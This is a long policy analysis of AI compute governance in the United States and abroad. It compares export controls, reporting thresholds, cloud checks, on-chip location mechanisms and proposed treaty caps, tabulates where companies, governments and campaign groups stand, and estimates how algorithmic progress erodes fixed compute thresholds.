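The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. This makes export controls the easiest instrument to defend in court, but removes two of the procedural safeguards that Sastry and colleagues want.

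The letter to Anthropic tested how far the act extends. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. There is some factual basis for invoking the diversion rule, since the models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws. But that rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, and the letter covered every foreign person.

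It also matters what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** They fit the legal definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the flaw.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work.
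- **Access to the model.** This best matches Anthropic's description of the order, but export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over a network.

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the legal framework at least plausible. The Cato Institute is more doubtful, quoting two lawyers who argue that export law is suited to separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. Mayer Brown calls Commerce's claim over access novel because it departs from the BIS opinions on remote access that industry has relied on. The firm also argues that Congress would not need to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power. The bill is only moderate evidence that BIS lacks the power, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

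If using a model over a network counts as an export, BIS could argue that renting a chip through the cloud does too, and it might not need the new act. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority. Such orders are hard to challenge in court because the government can lift one before a court rules.

Constitutional challenges are more likely to succeed against some policies than others. A chip is a physical product, so a free-speech challenge to an ordinary export control on chips would be weak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. Courts have required systems that license the publication of speech to provide clear standards,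 quick decisions and prompt judicial review.

The strength of a privacy claim depends on where the records are kept. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their banks kept about them. The government could cite that decision to demand a cloud company's billing records, but it would have a weaker case for collecting data from a chip in its owner's building.

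### Ball's partial acceptance

Ball shares the worries about power and privacy, but he does not reject every form of compute governance. In April 2025 he credited the export controls on China with limited success in restricting how much compute the country had for using AI throughout its economy. He didn't think they could stop China from building frontier models, which DeepSeek had partly shown it could do.

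Ball opposed adding more compute measures. He argues that controls on a valuable product encourage smuggling, and that governments respond to smuggling with wider controls. His example is the Biden administration's move from narrow "small yard" controls to the worldwide Diffusion Rule. He also thinks each new measure gives rivals another reason to build their own chips, a claim that other analysts dispute. Once rivals succeed, in his view, the United States can no longer use compute as a tool of foreign policy.

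Ball thinks it would be senseless to deny compute to companies within the United States. He grants that monitoring inside chips could help developers of open models, who can't see how people use what they release. But he objects that the government would be ordering manufacturers to put a security weakness in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a back door for surveillance. He compares this to the wiretap access that American law requires in telephone networks, which Chinese hackers exploited. The only domestic bargain he welcomes is faster federal permits for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity standards.

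Ball would regulate frontier companies mainly through private bodies. The government would authorise several of them, and developers could choose one to certify their safety practices. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer. Competition among the bodies should make it harder for any one of them to become a choke point, but they might lower their standards to attract the companies they judge. Ball proposes safeguards against this.

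By November 2025, Ball was asking Congress to tighten existing export controls. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee that gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines had helped China's chip industry advance rapidly. Much like the MATCH Act, he proposed trying diplomacy with allies first and imposing American controls on their companies if that failed.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with his warning about self-sufficiency, since denying China machines gives it a reason to build its own machines too. Ball's testimony suggests a possible answer, which is that China already intends to catch up in advanced chips within several years, so stricter controls would add little to its motivation but could deny it the equipment it needs.

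## Who accepts which instrument

Like Ball, most of the companies, governments and campaign groups in this debate accept some instruments and reject others. The table lists the positions of 17 of them, with the year of the evidence for each.

"Supports" means the actor has asked for the instrument or defended it. "Conditions" means the actor accepts some version of it and resists others. "None found" means no statement turned up, which doesn't imply the actor is neutral. The table marks positions inferred from an actor's conduct or from a broader proposal. The on-chip column covers everything from location checks to kill switches. The last column includes agreed limits on frontier AI that don't count compute, such as those Amodei and Pachocki have in mind.

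| Actor | Reporting thresholds | Export controls | Cloud checks | On-chip mechanisms | Worldwide limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supports (2025) | Supports (2025, 2026) | None found | Supports location checks (2026) | Conditions (2026) |
| OpenAI | Conditions (2023, 2024) | Conditions (2025) | None found | None found | Supports (2023, 2026) |
| Microsoft | Supports (2023) | Conditions (2025) | Supports (2023) | None found | None found |
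| Nvidia | None found | Conditions (2025, 2026) | Conditions (inferred, 2026) | Uses its own location tool (2026); opposes kill switches (2025) | None found |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | None found | Conditions (2023) | None found | Opposes a tracking mandate (2025, 2026) | None found |
| US Chamber of Commerce | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| CNAS authors | None found | Supports (2025) | None found | Supports (2024) | None found |
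| GovAI authors | Supports (2024) | None found | Supports checks, opposes a blanket ban (2023) | None found | None found |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Supports (2024) | Supports (undated) | Supports (inferred, 2024) | Supports location checks, opposes kill switches (undated) | None found |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None found | Supports (2025) | None found | None found | None found |
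| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Supports (2025) | Conditions (2025) | None found | Conditions (2025) | Supports (2025) |
| PauseAI | Supports (inferred, undated) | None found | None found | None found | Supports (undated) |
| Rep. Bill Foster | None found | Supports (inferred, 2025) | None found | Supports location checks and licences (2025, 2026) | None found |
| Trump administration | Opposes (inferred, 2025) | Conditions (2026) | Supports (2026) | Conditions (2025) | Opposes (2025) |
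| European Commission | Supports (2025) | Opposes limits on EU countries (2025) | None found | None found | None found |
| Chinese government | None found | Opposes US controls (2026) | None found | Opposes (inferred, 2025) | None found |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Supports (2024) | None found | None found | None found | Conditions (2024) |

### Anthropic's break with its trade association

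In early September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association, sent Congress a letter asking it to remove the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts from the defence bill. ITI argued that they would weaken America's position in world markets, and called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports all three bills and left ITI over the letter.

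Anthropic has consistently supported export controls. In the spring of 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia were attacking the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic said it "strongly supports" the rule and suggested three changes, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations*. One would have tightened the rule by reducing the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without a licence. By December 2026 Amodei was saying that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

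These positions cost Anthropic less than they would cost a chipmaker. Anthropic buys chips, so it loses no sales when Chinese companies can't get them, and some of those companies compete with it. An endorsement from Nvidia would be stronger evidence that the bills are workable, though Anthropic's interests don't make its argument wrong.

Anthropic's position on domestic rules has shifted more. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047, objecting among other things that the state could punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That bill required much less than SB 1047, so the shift may reflect the difference between the bills more than a change in the company's views.

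Amodei has moved furthest on worldwide limits. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but in September 2026 he proposed pacing, and in December he said he would back a verifiable freeze that included China. How much he has conceded depends on whether such a freeze is possible, because someone who believes China would never accept inspectors could make the same promise without expecting to have to keep it.

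The positions of ITI's other members, which include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, are less clear. ITI's spokesperson told Axios that the membership is "aligned" against the bills, but a trade association's position can reflect the views of the members that care most about an issue, while others care little. The table therefore doesn't use ITI's letter as evidence that OpenAI opposes location checks. For the same reason, it doesn't use the letter to fill in the row for the US Chamber of Commerce, which is a separate organisation.

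Two conservative groups, Heritage Action and American Compass, also support the bills. Heritage Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is best known for warning about human extinction, are therefore asking Congress for some or all of the same three measures.

### Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia says it accepts export controls in principle, but it has fought most attempts to extend them. In January 2025 it called the Diffusion Rule misguided. That December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he supported export controls but argued against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers first. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* quotes him calling the act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026)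 reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill.

One of the principles Huang set out in his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026 was that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Yet he had campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made America's first access to those chips legally enforceable. He may think the company can honour the principle without a legal duty, or that such a duty would delay sales even when no American customer was waiting.

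He has also changed his account of smuggling. In 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 1 December 2026, in a private interview with congressional investigators, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Two days later Huang went further in public, telling Senator Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

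The admission removes one argument against the Chip Security Act, that it would solve a problem that didn't exist. Nvidia can still object to the act's cost, its effect on foreign customers' trust, and letting the government decide how the checks work. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. He listed what Nvidia had done, including its Fleet Intelligence software, a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, but didn't endorse any of the three bills.

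Martin reports that Nvidia has also said it will apply the November rule on remote access to its business worldwide. This is weak evidence of what the company wants, since it has to obey the rule anyway. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes Huang as "standing firm" on those sales. His main argument is still that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market.

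The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has made a more limited complaint about export controls. In July 2023 it asked the Biden administration to delay further restrictions until it had consulted the industry more widely and coordinated with allies. The SIA could drop this complaint if those conditions were met. It has opposed a tracking mandate more firmly, and had not softened its position by March 2026, even though Nvidia had announced its own tracking tool three months earlier.

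### OpenAI and Microsoft since 2023

OpenAI's leaders were early supporters of international limits. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Its inspectors would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and governments could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use could help a great deal.

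In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that attached legal duties to a compute threshold, and told its sponsor that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from differing state laws. In the same submission, OpenAI accepted export controls aimed at China but wanted to open the American market to more countries than the Diffusion Rule did.

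OpenAI may have supported regulation while it was distant and resisted it once it came close. Or the company may never have changed its mind, because the 2023 essay was about future systems far more powerful than those of the time and warned against burdening anything weaker. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 fits the second reading better. It revives the idea of an agreed limit at a time when the limit would restrict OpenAI's own next models, although it relies on developers' promises instead of inspectors.

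In 2023, Microsoft asked for more regulation than most governments were considering. Its May paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Developers would have to give advance notice of large training runs, and cloud companies would have to carry out "know your customer" checks, as banks do.

In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, urged the Trump administration to drop the Diffusion Rule's export quotas for middle-tier countries, where Microsoft was building data centres, but to keep its security standards. That November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which Huang opposed.

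Microsoft's interests explain this pattern fairly well. It rents out computing power, so it could absorb the cost of identity checks more easily than a small competitor. A quota would have limited where it could build, while the GAIN AI Act would have put it ahead of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because in 2023 the company volunteered for licences that would have imposed real costs on it.

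### The Trump administration, the European Commission and China

The Trump administration ended the federal reporting programme within hours of taking office and later created the strictest cloud rule so far. President Trump revoked Biden's order without commenting separately on compute thresholds, so the administration's opposition to them in the table is an inference. The administration has explicitly opposed worldwide limits. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

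The administration has tightened and loosened export rules at the same time. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, November 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, and that documents showed the administration approving very large chip sales to Chinese companies. The administration takes a similar middle position on location checks. Kratsios has confirmed that it is exploring them, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

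Axios reports that the three chip bills went into the Senate's package of amendments after the White House gave technical assistance. Officials often give such help with bills they don't support, to avoid having to administer a badly written law. Still, the assistance suggests that the White House was not trying to block the bills in July.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, doubted in 2025 that location checks had much of a future. He told Transformer that they make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern might not last. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, had seen the White House give more weight to the market share of American chip companies. The H200 decision later that year supported their view, but the rules of November 2026 don't fit it.

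The European Commission supports compute thresholds at home and has opposed American limits on chip sales. Its guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. In January 2025, two of its senior members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the Diffusion Rule because it restricted sales to some EU countries and not others. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. These positions are consistent, because the Commission wants to know about powerful models sold in Europe and wants European companies to be able to train them.

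China objects to American controls as a whole. In July 2026, when the three bills were heading into the defence bill, embassy spokesman Liu Chang said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also quotes him telling Washington to stop turning trade and technology into weapons. Liu didn't distinguish between a ban on chips, pressure on Dutch machine makers and a requirement to track chips already sold.

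A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20 and referred to American lawmakers' plans for tracking. This suggests that the Chinese government opposes on-chip mechanisms, at least when Americans control them, but none of this is evidence of its view on a worldwide cap. A government could resent controls that apply only to itself and still consider a limit that binds its rival equally. MIRI's treaty depends on that possibility.

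### Campaigners who back the same bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, and Representative Bill Foster both support the Chip Security Act, but they want different things from chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the fund quotes Nvidia's demand for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and answers, "Neither do we." Foster wants chips that won't start without a valid licence. Such a licence would let somebody stop a chip from working, though not through a secret backdoor. The fund says a location check can never stop a chip from working.

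The two can cooperate for now because the bill covers only location. The fund tells readers that the bill forbids kill switches, when it just doesn't require them. If Foster introduces his licensing bill in 2027, the fund will have to oppose him or abandon some of what it has told companies about their privacy and control.

The fund compares the act favourably with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Security experts fought the chip and the government gave it up. The fund argues that location software couldn't read what a customer was computing, and that companies would keep the location data unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The trade groups complain that many secure data centres have no outside network connection, and the fund replies that the owners could use audits. These arguments depend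 on keeping the checks narrow, and they would not work for Foster's licences.

The fund argues differently for different instruments. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by American developers' models. The bill would also have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, and the fund's support for cloud checks in the table is inferred from this. In its material on chips, the fund barely mentions such catastrophes. It compares selling advanced chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters, and promises more exports to friendly countries. Members of Congress can accept that argument without believing that AI might escape human control.

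The House sponsors in May 2025 were four Republicans and four Democrats, including both parties' leaders on the House committee on China. In Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), Foster says the country has "the technical tools to prevent powerful AI technology from getting into the wrong hands". His support for export controls in the table is inferred from this statement, since a location check is of little use without a rule about where chips may go.

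Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, publicly opposed the renewed sale of H20 chips to China in July 2025. PauseAI, an international protest group, wants to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 everywhere until developers can make them safely. Under its proposal, an international agency would have to approve large training runs, which implies that someone must report them. MIRI agrees with PauseAI on these points and has also worked out how export controls and on-chip mechanisms would support its treaty.

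### Researchers in Washington and Oxford

Think tanks need separate treatment because their authors speak for themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) takes no institutional positions. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued for secure hardware in a 2024 CNAS report. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist called for much stronger enforcement against chip smuggling in another CNAS report. Fist therefore helped to write both a plan that could replace some sales bans and a plan to enforce the existing ones. The two plans are compatible because chips are already being smuggled and the hardware described in 2024 has yet to be built.

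Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, did much to develop the case for reporting thresholds and cloud checks. Heim and Koessler defended reporting thresholds. Egan and Heim defended cloud checks but opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. GovAI's on-chip cell in the table is empty because the joint paper by Sastry and colleagues, some of them from GovAI, states explicitly that it does not commit any author to any mechanism.

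### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed together

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Their first statement, from Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. The Beijing statement of March 2024 added compute as a criterion. It called for domestic registration of AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop dangerous models from spreading.

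The Beijing statement also proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. These red lines limit what systems do, and they would allow a training run of any size if its developer could show that the model was safe. The table therefore records conditional support for worldwide limits.

The scientists didn't endorse export controls. Chinese participants could hardly have signed a call to deny their own country chips, and the organisers may never have raised the subject. But the statements show that people can support registering training runs for reasons other than rivalry with China, the main reason American politicians give for most of the other instruments. The scientists signed as individuals, so the Chinese row in the table stays empty in the registration column. They also asked for each country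 to keep its own register, so a government would learn only about its own developers unless it and its rival agreed to share their records.

### What surveys asked

Very few surveys have covered the instruments one at a time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came closest with *Survey on Intermediate Goals in AI Governance* (March 2023). It invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied. They rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. This design is better than asking about regulation in general because a respondent could favour one hardware policy and oppose another.

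The survey has two serious limits as evidence about today's debate. The organisers chose people who already took the long-term risks of AI seriously, so the answers can't be generalised to all experts. The answers also date from late 2022, before GPT-4, the first compute threshold and every version of the Chip Security Act. Anyone who favoured export controls that autumn was judging rules a few weeks old, and might think differently of controls that follow a chip for years after its sale.

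A second expert survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* by Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023), asked what leading AI companies should do. The researchers sent it to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. For 49 of the 50 practices listed, more than half of the respondents somewhat or strongly agreed. The list included registering large training runs with a government beforehand. It also included identity checks on people who use powerful models, but not on people who rent chips.

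Such broad agreement calls for caution. The questions didn't mention what a practice would cost or ask respondents to choose between practices, and none of the listed practices would have denied chips to another country. Some respondents worked for the companies concerned. With 51 answers, each person counts for about two percentage points.

Public polls have mostly asked about a pause, and the answers vary with the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that over a thousand technology leaders had called for one. About 69% supported it. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a similar question that month but mentioned that experts disagreed, and it estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. The samples also differed, so the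 wording may not explain the whole 18-point gap.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. MIRI and PauseAI can reasonably cite this as support for their aim, but the figure combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban. The question also didn't mention inspectors, a limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites, or restrictions on research, so people who want superhuman AI delayed might still reject some of the measures needed to delay it.

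## Does training compute still show what a model can do?

Supporters of compute governance disagree partly over the empirical question of how closely a model's abilities still follow the compute used to train it. Reporting thresholds and treaty caps depend on that link being fairly stable. A legislature that writes 10^26 operations into a law assumes that models below that line are too weak to worry about and will stay so for some years. Export controls assume only that a developer with more chips does better than one with fewer. Someone who stops trusting thresholds can therefore consistently support export controls.

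### The case in 2024 and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler based their defence of thresholds on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute increases. The compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the strongest models usually came from the largest training runs.

They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between training compute and capability only gradually. Work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as using five to 20 times more training compute would, but they thought tests of the finished model would reveal the improvement. They also acknowledged that pre-training might one day matter less, which would make compute a poorer guide to risk.

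Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was much more critical that year, calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a line Ansari quotes. One reason is that a developer can improve a finished model without more training, for example by having it reason step by step or write several answers and choose the best. Ansari also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities with far less compute.

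Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They wanted thresholds to serve only as a first filter, followed by tests. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch some harmless large models, since testing will clear them. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody has to test it. The defence therefore works only if the most capable models still cross the threshold.

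### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said some of the models used considerably less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

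In 2024, BIS believed that the 10^26 threshold was above the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. The threshold was meant to cover the next generation, but two years later a leading developer had trained much of that generation without reaching it.

Counting reinforcement learning and other later training, as California does, wouldn't bring these models back above the line. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

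However, Kaplan wrote "most", and the exceptions may be the models that regulators care about most. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic still qualifies as a frontier developer, and the threshold still covers its strongest models. It doesn't cover the next tier down, and a competitor that trained only models of that size would fall below the threshold.

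McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on the 10^26 threshold can miss highly capable models. He said relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulators' reach.

### How fast algorithms improve

Measuring algorithmic progress means comparing models from different years, which is difficult because they rarely take the same tests. Most tests stop being useful within a few years, or even months, once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of model ability and test difficulty. The scale allows comparisons between models that have no test in common, and the method doesn't assume how ability grows with time or compute. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability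 falls about sixfold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves every eight months (about a 2.8-fold improvement a year), Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold a year, and Amodei's 2025 guess was about fourfold. These differences compound quickly, because a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years if efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year.

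| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Training compute still matters. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models trained with more compute generally scored higher on two sets of difficult tests. But newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. Compute predicts ability fairly well among models of the same age, but badly over the several years that a statutory threshold has to last.

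The estimates in the table also predate the acceleration of 2026. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to a passage quoted by dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, efficiency may now be improving faster than any row of the table suggests. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

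*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company may have got a single boost from the same technique at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A one-time boost would still have made a threshold chosen in 2023 less reliable, but a legislature could correct for it with one adjustment. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, each new threshold will go out of date sooner than the last.

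### Reinforcement learning and running models

In 2024 the stages after pre-training usually took very little compute. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning. In November dprkay thought reinforcement learning's share of training compute might be more than half, which would make it impossible to double again. That is an outsider's impression, but the share is clearly rising.

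This later training can make a model more capable, according to Anthropic's own figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's ability index, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen almost no difference between them.

Loss itself has recently fallen much faster at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Scaling laws normally predict smaller and smaller improvements from steady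 growth in compute, so either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal or its runs grew abruptly.

The sudden drop may have had both causes. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and then used computing power it already had. The drop would then be partly an effect of compute, and poor evidence that training compute no longer shows what a model can do.

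METR researchers have also pointed out that neither Epoch AI's index of model abilities nor METR's own shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (the text they produce while working on a problem). A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can do better on tests with little change in its pretraining loss.

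That is awkward for any rule based on training compute, because the reasoning happens after training. A legislature can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the operations customers will use later, which depend on how many questions they ask and how long they let the model think. One training run is also a small part of a company's compute bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $126 million, or 1.3% of that quarter's spending.

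### What sixfold progress does to each instrument

The next table applies the sixfold estimate to a model that needs 10^26 operations today. It holds chip prices constant and assumes 40% utilisation, as before.

| What it takes to train the same model | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at $1.80 per chip-hour | $126 million | $21 million | $3.5 million |
| Time on 760 H100s, the limit in BIS's remote-access rule | 10.5 years | 21 months | 3.5 months |
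| Time on 16 H100s, the limit outside monitored sites in MIRI's draft treaty | 500 years | 83 years | 14 years |
| On-chip licences of 10^21 operations each | 100,000 | About 16,700 | About 2,800 |

As training needs less compute, reporting duties are the first rules to become less effective. Within two years, a company could train a model as capable as one that barely crosses California's threshold today, using less than a thirtieth of the compute, without ever counting as a frontier developer. The state would still learn about the largest training runs, which may produce the most dangerous new abilities, but not about the much larger number of companies repeating what the leaders did two years earlier.

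The same arithmetic makes BIS's low limit for cloud rules easier to defend. In two years, a cluster of only 760 H100s could take about three months to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The 2024 proposal would have had providers report foreign customers' runs only above 10^26 operations, so it would have missed such a run.

The treaty caps have a bigger problem, because they are meant to last. MIRI's researchers cited a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. If the gain is sixfold, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below their 10^24 ban threshold in about two years and seven months. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could train such a model in about 141 days, whereas at the threefold rate they would need more than six years. A coalition could lower its caps, but it would soon be regulating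 single servers.

On-chip licences that ration operations have the same weakness, since the issuer would have to allow fewer and fewer operations to prevent the same result. Location checks are unaffected, because they don't depend on how efficiently a chip's owner uses it.

Better algorithms weaken export controls less than they weaken other compute policies. They make every chip more useful in both China and the United States, so the side with more chips keeps an advantage. But the controls can only briefly keep a rival from gaining a particular ability. A developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's leading models in about 15 months, if it had equally good algorithms.

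### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But with sixfold progress each year, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would need to be lowered again.

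A lower threshold also covers more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. These median projections are based on how fast training runs were growing, and the true counts will be lower if outsiders overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's. A fixed threshold can still cover more models each year as companies spend more, while missing a growing number of capable models because developers get more capability from each operation.

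Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, a training run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations next year would count as about 10^26 in today's terms. This addresses the problem directly, but the regulator would need to know how efficient each company's methods were. Companies guard that information closely, and published estimates of the average efficiency gain range from 2.8-fold to sixfold a year.

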